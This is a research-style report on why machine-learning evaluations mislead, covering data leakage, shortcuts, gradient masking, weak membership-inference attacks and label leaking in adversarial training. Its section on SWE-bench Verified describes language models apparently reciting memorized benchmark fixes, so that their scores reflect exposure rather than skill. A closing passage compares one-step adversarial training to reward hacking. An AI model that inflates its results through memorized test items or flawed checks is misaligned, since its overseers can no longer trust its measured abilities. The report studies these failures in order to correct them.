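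Research on autism suggests that illegitimate inputs, which were absent from this experiment, can have a larger effect than the other kinds of leak. According to *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, the best entries in a challenge with hidden test data reached an AUC of about 0.80 from brain scans, and 0.72 on scans from an outside site. Studies that add questionnaire data report 95% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, but that can't explain so wide a gap. Clinicians diagnose autism by observing behavior, so a questionnaire about behavior may nearly contain the diagnosis.

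### Contaminated benchmarks for language models

A language model that has trained on the test items has the same advantage as a model whose training and test sets share duplicate records, but outsiders can't compare its training data with the test set. Programming benchmarks are especially exposed because they draw on public code that model developers also want for training.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. In each, the model is given a real bug report and must change the project's code to fix the bug. The solution counts only if it passes two sets of hidden tests, one checking that the bug is gone and the other that the change hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks to remove unfair ones, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. Progress then slowed, with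 the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the benchmark's flaws and announces that the company has stopped publishing its scores on it.

The auditors looked at 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests were too narrow. One required a function named "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix with a different name would fail. Others were too wide, such as a test that covered three bugs when the task described only one.

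The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which the auditors had picked from those that models often failed. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, are therefore known to be flawed, plus any flawed ones among the remaining 362. A model that could fix every bug but could not guess unstated requirements would score at most about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

The models may have come so close partly because they had memorized some of the tasks. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models for knowledge of the tasks, varying its approach over up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one bug report and its fix when given only the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another fix word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the bug report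 did not call for, and the model's written reasoning identified roughly which later version of the software had introduced it.

Tests that reject correct solutions make the score too low, and exposure to the benchmark in training makes it too high. These errors don't cancel out, because exposure helps most on the tasks with unfair tests, where a model trained on the original fix can reproduce the function name the tests require. If two models are equally good at programming, the one that has memorized more of the benchmark will score higher. This is why OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure.

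The audit doesn't establish how much of any model's score comes from memory. A model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out, and the published examples of recitation cover only a few tasks. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people measure coding ability, but the research institute Epoch AI also found fault with the benchmark after its own review, labeling it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

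### Shortcuts survive a clean split

A researcher can avoid every splitting error in the table of leaks and still get an inflated score. Geirhos and colleagues rank decision rules by the range of data they work on. A memorized list of answers works only on the training set. A shortcut also works on a test set from the same source, and the intended rule works on data from other sources as well. Researchers can therefore use an ordinary test set to detect memorization, but not to distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

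In a well-known example, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined which parts of a photograph an image classifier relied on. For many pictures of horses, it relied on a photographer's tag in the corner. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labeled the car a horse. The test score could not reveal this shortcut because the tag appeared on horse pictures in both the training and test sets.

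Medical images contain less visible tags. Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that models trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's chest X-rays did not generalize to another's, because the hospitals produce their images in slightly different ways. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) attributes this to classifiers relying on physical features of the scanner. In a collection of images from different places, the scanner can be a good predictor of who is ill, even though it has no effect on a patient's lungs.

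The shortcut in a text dataset can be as simple as article length. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) studied a collection of about 10,000 Urdu news articles, half of them fake. The fake articles averaged 117 words and the real ones 35, because the real ones tended to be short agency reports and the fake ones longer opinion pieces. A language model trained on 80% of the collection did very well on the other 20%, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.929. Haroon then trained the model on the whole collection and tested it on a different one, where real and fake articles both averaged 160 to 170 words. The model classified 99.7% of these articles as fake, but only about half were, so its accuracy was close to chance.

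Training on the second collection and testing on the first worked much better, with an F1 score of 0.771. This fits the explanation that the model trained on the first collection had learned to treat long articles as fake, since almost everything in the second collection is long by the standards of the first. Subject matter may also have contributed, because one collection has more politics and the other has more cricket and entertainment.

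A misleading clue in the data doesn't always become a shortcut. For Bell and colleagues, it depends on how strongly the clue goes with the label, how easily the model can learn the clue, and how easily it can learn the real task. A model that sees only in shades of gray can't use color, however well color predicts the label. They measure the combined effect by comparing two versions of a model on the group of test items where the ordinary version does worst, such as waterbirds photographed on land:

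$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{model discouraged from using the clue})}{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

The discouraged model is trained with extra weight on small groups, which raises the penalty for using a rule like "water in the background means waterbird". If *K* is near zero, the clue makes little difference. On Waterbirds, a benchmark built around misleading backgrounds, *K* was 1.32. On a set of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, where the clue was the continent, *K* was only 0.22, since a picture of a plant rarely reveals its continent. When Bell and colleagues blurred the Waterbirds backgrounds with noise, *K* fell, as it should.

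They also compared 22 training methods, most of them meant to prevent shortcuts, and the best one on Waterbirds was the second-worst on another benchmark, NICO++. A good score for avoiding one shortcut is weak evidence that a method will avoid others. No one knows how many published results depend on shortcuts. Arp and colleagues found misleading correlations in 20% of the security papers they reviewed, but note that such correlations often go unnoticed.

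### Where leakage ends and shortcuts begin

Leakage usually comes from faulty procedure. Researchers can remove it, and the resulting inflation in the test score, using the same records if they delete duplicates, split by patient instead of by image, and prepare the training data separately from the test data. These steps don't remove shortcuts. If fake articles are longer than real ones in the whole collection, they will be longer in both halves of any random split, so a model can still use length to tell them apart in the test.

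Illegitimate inputs complicate this rule. Blood-pressure drugs also appear in both halves of any random split, but using them as an input counts as leakage because the model would not have this information when a doctor needs a prediction for a patient without a diagnosis. In contrast, the model would still have an article's length in real use, since anyone with the article can count its words, but the length would no longer point to the right answer. It therefore helps to ask whether a correct split would remove a suspicious clue and whether the model would have that clue in real use. A clue is a shortcut if it remains after a correct split and is available in real use, but no longer points to the right answer there.

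Researchers classify the hospital X-rays differently. Kapoor and Narayanan list them as leakage, under sampling bias, while Bell and colleagues treat them as a spurious correlation. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage, but they include it because, like other leaks, it comes from a misleading link between inputs and outcome and has the same effect on the score. By the two questions above, the X-rays are a shortcut, because every hospital's images carry traces of a scanner. The label matters less than the remedy, which is to test on images from other hospitals, since no new split of the old images would help.

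Some recent cases have features of both leakage and shortcuts. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined CLADDER, a program that writes yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. CLADDER can produce new questions at any time, so a model can't just have memorized the test. They generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a simple model made of many decision trees, on superficial features of the wording and numbers. It answered 87% of the questions correctly. Many questions about average effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease.

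Language models can pick up these patterns too. Four models that had probably never seen CLADDER scored between 52% and 64% at first. After training on 16,000 examples, all four scored above 94%, although one was about ten times the size of another. CLADDER questions have been public since 2023, so companies may well have trained today's leading models on some of them. Those models often score above 90% on CLADDER, and they lose at most about four points when the questions omit the causal structure that a proper answer requires. On CounterBench, a separate benchmark with similar questions, the leading models that Clarke and colleagues tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is no better than guessing.

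If this explanation is right, the training data contained no test questions but did expose the models to patterns in how the program writes them. This problem depends on the training data, as contamination does, but persists on a completely new test set, as a shortcut does. The evidence for exposure is indirect, since the companies don't publish their training data. The explanation is also complicated by the random forest, which was trained only on CLADDER but scored 79.1% on CounterBench. The two benchmarks therefore seem to share some superficial patterns that the leading models evidently weren't relying on.

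Whether a clue is misleading depends on the model's purpose. As Arp and colleagues point out, a correlation that is spurious in one setting may be a valid signal in another. Suppose a hospital sends its sickest patients to one scanner. Traces of that scanner then help to predict illness there, and a tool built only for that hospital could use them for as long as the routine lasts. But a tool for all hospitals could not rely on them, and they would not support a claim to have found signs of disease in the lungs. Arp and colleagues therefore advise researchers to define the objective before they train a model, and then to check whether the correlations it has learned serve that objective.

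## Is the error of the same kind in each case?

Leakage and shortcuts distort estimates of average performance, while gradient masking prevents an attack from finding the maximum loss. This difference determines whether evaluators know the direction of the error and how they can reduce it.

### An average over the wrong items

Let *m* be a model, ℓ its loss on one item, and *D* the population of items that a claim is about. The expected loss is the average over that whole population:

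$$R_D(m) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(m(x),y)\big]$$

A researcher estimates it by drawing *n* items and averaging the loss over them. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(m(x_i),y_i)\Big] = R_D(m)$$

If many researchers each drew their own test set, their results would scatter around the true value without tending to be too high or too low. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the error rate, and accuracy is 1 minus the error rate.

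The second equation holds only if the test items come from *D* and the researcher fixed the model without using them. Leakage and shortcuts each break one of these conditions. The test average is then still a good estimate of the loss on items like those in the test set, but the claim is about a different quantity. The stars-and-moons test, for instance, accurately measured the network's low loss on pictures with the usual arrangement.

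For duplicates, the size of the error follows from a short formula. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, derived it for models that learn from program code, which contains many near-copies because software engineers reuse each other's files:

$$\hat{f} = (1-d)\,\bar{f} + d\,\beta$$

Here $\hat{f}$ is the measured score, *d* is the share of the dataset made up of repeat copies, $\bar{f}$ is the score with each item counted once, and β is the average score on the repeat copies. In the ten code collections that Allamanis examined, *d* ranged from 4.7% to 68.7%, and duplication inflated some performance measures by up to 100%.

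The same arithmetic applies to test items that duplicate training items. Suppose 30% of the items in a test are duplicates, which the model gets right every time, and it gets 70% of the others right. The report says

$$0.7 \times 70\% + 0.3 \times 100\% = 79\%$$

although users with new questions will see 70%. The numbers are invented, but the 30% is realistic. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) describes a manual check in which between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set.

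As with other leaks, whether 79% is wrong depends on the claim it is used to support. Allamanis gives the example of a tool that makes deliberately obscured programs readable. Such programs often contain copied libraries, so the tool's test set should contain duplicates too.

### A maximum that the attack may not reach

A robustness claim is about the worst allowed alteration of each input, so its formula contains a maximum inside the average. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call this quantity the adversarial risk:

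$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x' \in N_\varepsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, $N_\varepsilon(x)$ is the set of allowed alterations of *x*, and "sup" means the largest value that the loss reaches, or comes arbitrarily close to, in that set. An attack *f* returns only one altered input for each original, so the evaluator measures

$$\hat{L}(\theta,f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(m_\theta(f(\theta,x,y)),y)\big]$$

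and the obscurity of the model to that attack is the difference:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta,f)$$

Obscurity can't be negative, because the attack returns an altered input from the allowed set, and the loss on that input is at most the largest loss in the set. This is true for every input, so it is also true for the average. On the same inputs, the reported loss is therefore never above the true loss, and the reported robust accuracy is never below the true robust accuracy. This assumes that the attack stays within the perturbation budget. If a programming error let it exceed the budget, the reported loss could be too high.

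Obscurity depends on both the model and the attack, so a model can have high obscurity to one attack and almost none to another. Nobody can compute it exactly, because that would require knowing the true maximum, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound. If a model is 75% accurate against one attack and 10% accurate against another, its obscurity to the weaker attack is at least 65 percentage points.

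Uesato and colleagues used this reasoning to test five defenses. They first reproduced the kind of evaluation each defense had passed, then looked for a better attack. Because they standardized the conditions, their starting figures may differ from the designers' figures given earlier.

| Defense | Accuracy in the original kind of evaluation | Accuracy against the strongest attack found | Obscurity |
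|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 75% | under 10% | over 65 points |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | under 1% | over 35 points |
| High-level guided denoiser | 75% | 0% | 75 points |
| Adversarial training | 47% | just under 47% | just over 0 points |

The better attack on PixelDefend and JPEG compression estimates which direction raises the loss without using the model's gradient. It changes every pixel by a small amount, up or down at random, then makes the opposite changes and compares the two losses. Averaging over many random patterns gives the direction. Because the steps have a real size, the attack can detect a rise beyond a flat stretch. In the one-dimensional example, the masked model's slope at 0.50 is zero, but comparing the loss at 0.50 with the loss at 0.58 reveals the jump.

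The denoiser, a network that cleans up images before classification, had the largest gap of the five although it did not mask the gradient. It had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers had no access to it. Its original white-box evaluation used images made to fool the classifier without the denoiser. When Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary projected gradient descent on the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. Obscurity therefore includes any case where an attack fails to find adversarial examples that exist, and gradient masking is one cause.

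Adversarial training served as a comparison because there was no prior reason to expect high obscurity there. The gradient-free attack left the adversarially trained model with 51% accuracy, so it was weaker overall than the gradient attack. Only 0.2% of images withstood the gradient attack but not the gradient-free one. The paper calls this evidence "far from conclusive", but it does show that the gradient-free attack doesn't break every defense.

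### What ten times more data does

Take the masked classifier from the beginning of the report, with slightly different numbers. Of 1,000 images, it labels 900 correctly. An attack flips 300 of these to a wrong label, although 850 can be flipped. The evaluator reports

$$\frac{900 - 300}{1000} = 60\% \qquad\text{while the truth is}\qquad \frac{900-850}{1000} = 5\%$$

An obvious response to a doubtful score is to collect a larger test set. The usual 95% interval around a measured share *p* is about $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so ten times more items make it about three times narrower. Here is what happens in the two examples if the new items come from the same source and the evaluator runs the same attack:

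| | True value | Reported | Interval with 1,000 items | Interval with 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 70% | 79% | 76.5% to 81.5% | 78.2% to 79.8% |
| Masking | 5% | 60% | 57.0% to 63.0% | 59.0% to 61.0% |

Neither interval contains the true value at either size. With only 50 items, the interval for the leakage example would be about 68% to 90%, which includes the true 70% only because it is so wide. Collecting more data narrows the interval around the wrong value, which makes the researcher more confident in it.

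The reason is visible when the reported loss is split into its parts. Let *T* be the population that the test items actually represent, duplicates included. Then

$$\text{benchmark loss} = R_D + \text{sampling error} + (R_T - R_D)$$

$$\text{loss under attack} = L + \text{sampling error} - \text{obscurity}$$

Only the sampling error shrinks as the test set grows. The last term in the leakage example (21% − 30% = −9 points) and the obscurity in the masking example (95% − 40% = 55 points) do not depend on *n*.

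However, the term $R_T - R_D$ can be positive or negative, because a test set can be harder or easier than the task, whereas obscurity can only make the loss look too small. So when two valid attacks on the same images give different robust accuracies, the lower figure is closer to the truth. An evaluator can also combine the attacks. Suppose a second attack on the 1,000 images flips 500, including 250 that the first did not. Together the attacks flip 550, so robust accuracy is at most 35%, lower than either attack gives alone.

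Nothing like this works for leakage. If one test set gives 79% and another gives 74%, the lower score may come from the cleaner test, or from one with wrong answers in its answer key. The scores don't show which test is better, so the researcher has to examine how each test set was made.

More searching reduces obscurity only if it can find something new, which taking more steps along a zero gradient can't do. It also never shows how much obscurity remains. A mathematical proof that no allowed alteration works would set a minimum for the model's true robustness, and so limit how large the error could be.

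### Weak attacks in privacy research

Research on the privacy of training data is a good test of this distinction, because researchers can use the same experiment to try to show that a defense stops an attack or that an attack succeeds. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a model guesses whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in its training data. Records in the training data are called members.

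A defense's privacy score, like robust accuracy, depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it. Many attacks rely on models tending to be more confident about records they trained on. A defense can block these attacks by hiding or altering the confidence scores. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) calls this "confidence masking" and shows that it fails against an attacker who uses only the model's predicted labels. MemGuard, for example, stopped attacks that relied on confidence but barely affected the label-only ones.

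The problem was still common several years later. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-tested five defenses on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They started from LiRA, a strong general attack in which the attacker trains many models, some with the record in question and some without it, and checks which group the victim model's confidence fits better. They measured the share of members that the attacker identified while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of non-members as members.

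One of the defenses, HAMP, replaces the confidence figures with random ones that keep the labels in the same order. Against HAMP, LiRA identified only 2.1% of the members. Aerni and colleagues then used a test that requires no confidence figures. They checked whether the model correctly labeled 18 slightly shifted or mirrored copies of each image, and identified almost three times as many members. They compare such weak evaluations to early evaluations of defenses against adversarial examples.

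A weak attack explains only part of the underestimate. Privacy evaluations usually average over all records, but each person in the data wants to know whether an attacker can identify their own record. Against an ordinary undefended model, LiRA identified 4% of members on average, but for the most vulnerable image it succeeded 99.9% of the time across repeated training runs. Both figures come from the same attack, so a better attack would not have closed this gap.

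Aerni and colleagues illustrate the problem with an absurd "defense" that publishes whether one particular person was in the data and reveals nothing else. For a dataset of size |*D*|, any attack then satisfies

$$\text{share of members identified} \le \text{share of non-members accused} + \frac{1}{|D|}$$

With 1,000 records, the rate of correct accusations exceeds the rate of false ones by 0.1 percentage points, and with 10,000 records by 0.01. Adding data therefore makes the defense look better, even though it still exposes the same person.

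This error combines the two kinds. The evaluator reports the wrong quantity, as with leakage, by taking an average over people instead of the maximum. Because an average can't exceed the maximum, the error can only go in one direction, as with masking. When Aerni and colleagues corrected for both problems, by adapting the attacks and aiming them at records chosen to resemble the most vulnerable ones, the share of members identified rose by a factor of 2 to more than 50. The ranking of the five defenses also changed. One that trains its final model only on synthetic images had looked like one of the most private but was in fact the second-worst.

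### Easy test sets in privacy research

To show that an attack works, its designers need members and non-members that differ only in membership. Since the training data of large language models is often secret, researchers have had to assemble both groups afterward. The benchmark WikiMIA uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. An attacker could tell these apart by looking for recent dates.

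Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well this works for an attacker who never queries the model. On WikiMIA, the best published attack identified 43.2% of members while wrongly labelling 5% of non-members as members. Checking the dates mentioned in each text identified 52.3%, and a simple classifier based on which words occur identified 94.7%. Such "blind" methods beat the best published results on all eight datasets examined, though by less than one percentage point on three of them.

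Some of the differences they exploited were hard to foresee:

- One dataset used old books of similar age from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The non-members had joined the library later, when the links in its standard preface ended in ".html" instead of ".htm". Details of this kind let a blind method identify 55.1% of members at a 1% false-accusation rate, compared with 18.8% for the best attack.
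- Another paired scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" (released that month) or a term from a conference deadline.
- A third used image captions. The non-members' captions came from a translation program that never produced certain characters, so their presence pointed to a member.

These datasets can't show whether an attack extracts anything from a model, because an attack could do well on them just by responding to the age of a text. The problem also affects the study of contamination, where researchers use membership inference to find out whether a model has trained on test items.

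*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds two groups that differ only in membership. The developers of the Pythia language models published the shuffled order of their training data and copies of the models saved during training. For a copy saved at step 97,000, the data used before that step are members and the data used afterward are non-members. Since the order was random, the two groups come from the same population. Blind classifiers performed about as well as guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. Their AUCs were between 0.490 and 0.505.

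None of six published attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any of the five model sizes tested. One of them, Min-K%++, had been the best attack on WikiMIA, with an AUC of 0.839, but scored between 0.489 and 0.499 here. The two evaluations used different models, which may account for some of the drop, but the blind results on WikiMIA suggest that the test set accounts for much of it.

Concluding from failed attacks that language models leak little about their training data would repeat the mistake of trusting a failed search. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) reports that LiRA, an attack that requires training many additional models, worked on language models with up to a billion parameters, although its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Wang and colleagues left LiRA out because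 it required too much compute. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) proves that in some simple settings, an attack can succeed only if the attacker has many more samples from the population than the model trained on, so an attacker with that much data could succeed where existing attacks fail.

A clean test set therefore removes the bias that favors the attack but not the one that favors the defense. The AUC of 0.5 is a fair measure of those six attacks, but it is only a lower bound on how much the models reveal.

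### Which side each artifact favors

An easy test set helped the attacks in these examples, but it can also hurt them. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the fully public training data of the OLMo 2 language models and matched members to non-members in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. The best attack reached an average AUC of 0.68. They then replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones, so that the groups differed in more than membership. The AUC of individual attacks changed by up to 0.42, rising for some and falling for others. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the same mismatch raised one attack's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31.

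The attacks in that comparison follow fixed rules, such as guessing that a text is a member if it is easy for the model to predict. If the randomly chosen members happen to be harder to predict than the non-members, that difference makes the attack less accurate. The blind classifiers of Das and colleagues learned from labeled examples which differences indicated membership, so they could use a difference in either direction.

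Although leakage and shortcuts can mathematically either raise or lower scores, they usually raise them, probably for two reasons. Training rewards a model for using whatever helps on data like the test data, including clues that will be absent or useless later. Researchers then keep and publish the methods that score highest. Where neither applies, scores can be too low instead. Rosenblatt and colleagues found a leak that lowered scores because it removed useful information, and some tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions.

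A flawed test set tends to favor whoever claims that a method can do something, such as the builder of an accurate model or the designer of a privacy attack. A weak search favors whoever claims that something doesn't exist, such as adversarial examples within the budget or a way to identify members of the training set, because it can miss real failures but can't find ones that don't exist. Robust accuracy measured with a valid attack is therefore an upper limit, apart from sampling error, even if the attack is weak. An ordinary benchmark score can't be read as a limit until someone has checked the test set.

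| | Leakage | Shortcut | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is corrupted | The separation between the test and what the model or its builder already knows | The match between the test items and the task | The search for the worst alteration of each input |
| Direction of error | Usually too high, sometimes too low | Usually too high, but not by necessity | Robust accuracy is never too low on the same inputs |
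| Effect of more data | From the same flawed procedure, a narrower interval around the wrong number | From the same source, a narrower interval around the wrong number; data from elsewhere can expose the error | With the same attack, a narrower interval around the wrong number |
| Repair | Remove the leaked information and test again, with new items if the model has already trained on the old ones | Test on items where the clue no longer goes with the answer | Use attacks adapted to the defense and keep the worst result for each input |

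## Can the artifacts overlap or cause one another?

A leak and a weak search for adversarial examples can inflate the same score, and one training procedure can cause both. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports both problems from adversarial training on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

### A leak on top of a weak search

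They trained a network called Inception v3 on batches of 32 photographs. In each batch they replaced half of the photographs with adversarial versions, which they made with the fast gradient sign method from the network's current parameters. They then tested the network on 50,000 other photographs, with and without the same attack. The first row of this table gives its accuracy:

| Budget ε, out of 255 | 0 (unaltered) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
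|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test attack use the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Training and test attack don't use it | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The attack in the first row made the photographs easier to classify, by 10 to 12 percentage points. A simplified model shows how this can happen. Take two classes, with the label *y* equal to +1 or −1, and a model that multiplies the inputs by weights *w* and predicts the sign of the sum. The loss is low when the sum has the same sign as *y*, so the fast gradient sign method pushes the sum the other way:

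$$x' = x - \varepsilon \, y \cdot \text{sign}(w)$$

Every image with *y* = +1 gets the same added pattern, and every image with *y* = −1 gets the opposite one. A more flexible model can learn to recognize the two patterns and infer the label from them, even when the photograph is ambiguous. In a deep network the pattern differs from image to image, but Kurakin and colleagues believe that a single step still produces patterns simple and predictable enough for the network to recognize.

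Label leaking occurs when a network classifies an altered image correctly if the attack used the image's true label, but incorrectly if it didn't. This is leakage through the inputs, because a real attacker has no reason to encode the correct label in the image.

Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an adversarially trained digit classifier from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's 2014 paper and found that it leaked too, on 79 of 10,000 test digits. The effect had gone unnoticed for two years because the attack caused far more errors than that, so overall accuracy still fell.

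To remove the leak, they used an attack that never looks at the true label. It takes one step toward the class that the network considers least likely:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y_{\text{least likely}})\big)$$

The second row of the table shows a network trained and tested this way. It is a few points less accurate on altered images than on unaltered ones, as one would expect of a good defense. In another run, a network trained the same way scored 77.6% on unaltered images and 73.9% at ε = 16, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network at the same ε.

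The iterative version of the attack, which takes 20 small steps toward the least likely class instead of one large one, cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 16. An ordinary network scored 0.7%, so adversarial training gave almost no protection against this attack.

The leak can't explain the fall from 73.9% to 1.5%, because neither attack uses the true label. The two attacks have the same budget and target but differ in how long they search. The figures come from separate measurements, but clean accuracy differed by only 0.2 points between them. Exposing the leak didn't require a longer search, because removing the true label from a one-step attack was enough to bring accuracy on altered images back below clean accuracy.

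At ε = 16, accuracy was 15 points lower when the attack did not use the true label, and 72 points lower when it searched for longer. The first figure is only rough, because Kurakin and colleagues changed the attack in training as well as in the test. The smaller error still attracted more attention, because altered inputs should not be easier to classify than clean ones, while the larger error produced a believable score of 73.9%.

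### Does the network have to see the label in training?

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found that label leaking can persist even when the training images don't contain the labels. This would not be expected if label leaking came from the network learning to read labels from its training images. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 using only the least-likely-class attack. It classified 92.3% of unaltered test images correctly, but 95.2% of images altered with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 16. They concluded that label leaking is "a natural result of the adversarial training".

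However, they used the true label to alter their test images. When they altered the images without it, the same network scored 90.7%, below its clean accuracy. So their result shows that the label can enter for the first time in the test, not that altered images become easier when the label plays no part.

They offer an explanation in terms of the loss surface. Let *g* be the gradient at the unaltered image. As the fast gradient sign method moves the image along sign(*g*), the loss changes at the rate

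$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon} L\big(x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)\big) = \nabla L\big(x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)\big) \cdot \text{sign}(g)$$

The rate at which the loss rises as the attack moves the input is positive at the start. But in the adversarially trained networks, the gradient a short distance away was slightly negatively correlated with the gradient at the start. If the rate turns negative, moving further lowers the loss, and the attack ends up helping the network.

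On this account, label leaking would be an extreme case of gradient masking, since the gradient points the attack in a direction that soon becomes wrong. Na and colleagues avoid that term because the network still has a usable gradient at the image, but Ian Goodfellow's description of masking includes gradients that point the wrong way. The evidence for the mechanism is modest. Na and colleagues measured the negative correlation on 128 images, in 20-layer networks, and only between about ε = 1 and ε = 4, while the 95.2% figure comes from a much deeper network at ε = 16.

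Some evidence also supports the original explanation. In an appendix, Kurakin and colleagues compare networks trained on different attacks and tested with the fast gradient sign method. At ε = 8, the network trained on adversarial images made with the true label scored 85.3%, over ten points above its clean accuracy of 74.9%. The one trained on images made with the least likely class scored 76.2%, almost the same as its clean accuracy of 76.3%. True labels in training therefore aren't necessary for the effect, but they made it much larger on ImageNet.

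### Training that weakens its own attack

The weak search survived the removal of the label, so it needs an explanation of its own. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced it to the training objective. Ideally, adversarial training would find the model *h* with the lowest average loss on the worst allowed alteration of each image. Finding that worst case at every training step is expensive, so one-step training uses the result of a one-step attack in its place:

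$$h^* = \arg\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(h(x_{\text{FGSM}}), y)\big]$$

Two very different models can bring this quantity close to zero. In one of them,

$$L(h^*(x_{\text{FGSM}}), y) \approx \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(h^*(x'), y) \approx 0$$

which means that no allowed alteration does any damage. In the other,

$$L(h^*(x_{\text{FGSM}}), y) \ll \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(h^*(x'), y)$$

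which means that damaging alterations exist and the one-step attack misses them. They call this second solution a degenerate minimum. It follows from the definition of obscurity. The loss that training minimizes is the true worst-case loss minus the obscurity, so training can reduce it by making the model more robust or by making the attack worse. The objective doesn't distinguish between the two.

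To see which had happened, they examined the network from the ImageNet experiment. They divided the loss that the one-step attack reached by the loss that an iterative attack reached, averaging over 1,000 images. The ratio was 19% for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. A second type of network showed a similar drop, from 17% to 8%. These ratios may be too high, because the iterative attack may also have missed the true maximum.

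The gradient's average size was 0.17 in the adversarially trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one, so it had not vanished. The loss surface bends sharply close to each image, so the slope at the image poorly predicts the loss a little further out. This kind of masking differs from the flat stretch in the earlier one-dimensional example, and checking only for zero gradients would have missed it.

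Here is the share of 10,000 images that each network got wrong under four attacks with the same budget:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One step along the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step computed on another, undefended network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps along the network's own gradient | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

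An attacker with access to a model's internals should do better than one without. This was true for the ordinary network, which made far fewer errors when the alterations were made using another network. The adversarially trained network instead made more errors on these transferred alterations. Kurakin and colleagues had expected their network to resist transferred attacks because the iterative attacks that broke it transferred poorly, but one-step attacks from an undefended network transferred well enough to fool it.

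The last attack uses half of its budget to move every pixel up or down at random, then computes a gradient. The random step takes the image out of the region where the loss surface bends. This attack worked better on the adversarially trained network than two gradient steps did, so the network's own gradient was worse than a random direction for the first step.

Tramèr and colleagues tried the images on a third network, Inception v4, and ruled out the simpler explanation that the adversarially trained network had just got used to one style of altered image. Images made on the ordinary Inception v3 caused errors 39.2% of the time, and images made on the adversarially trained version only 31.1%. The attack produced weaker images when run on the adversarially trained network, whichever network then classified them.

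They compare this to reward hacking, where an agent scores well on its formal objective through behavior that its designer didn't intend. The comparison is apt in one important respect, because training uses the attack to measure the loss while adjusting parameters that also determine how well the attack works. It is otherwise loose, since an image classifier takes no actions and has no plan, and training moved its parameters to wherever the measured loss was low.

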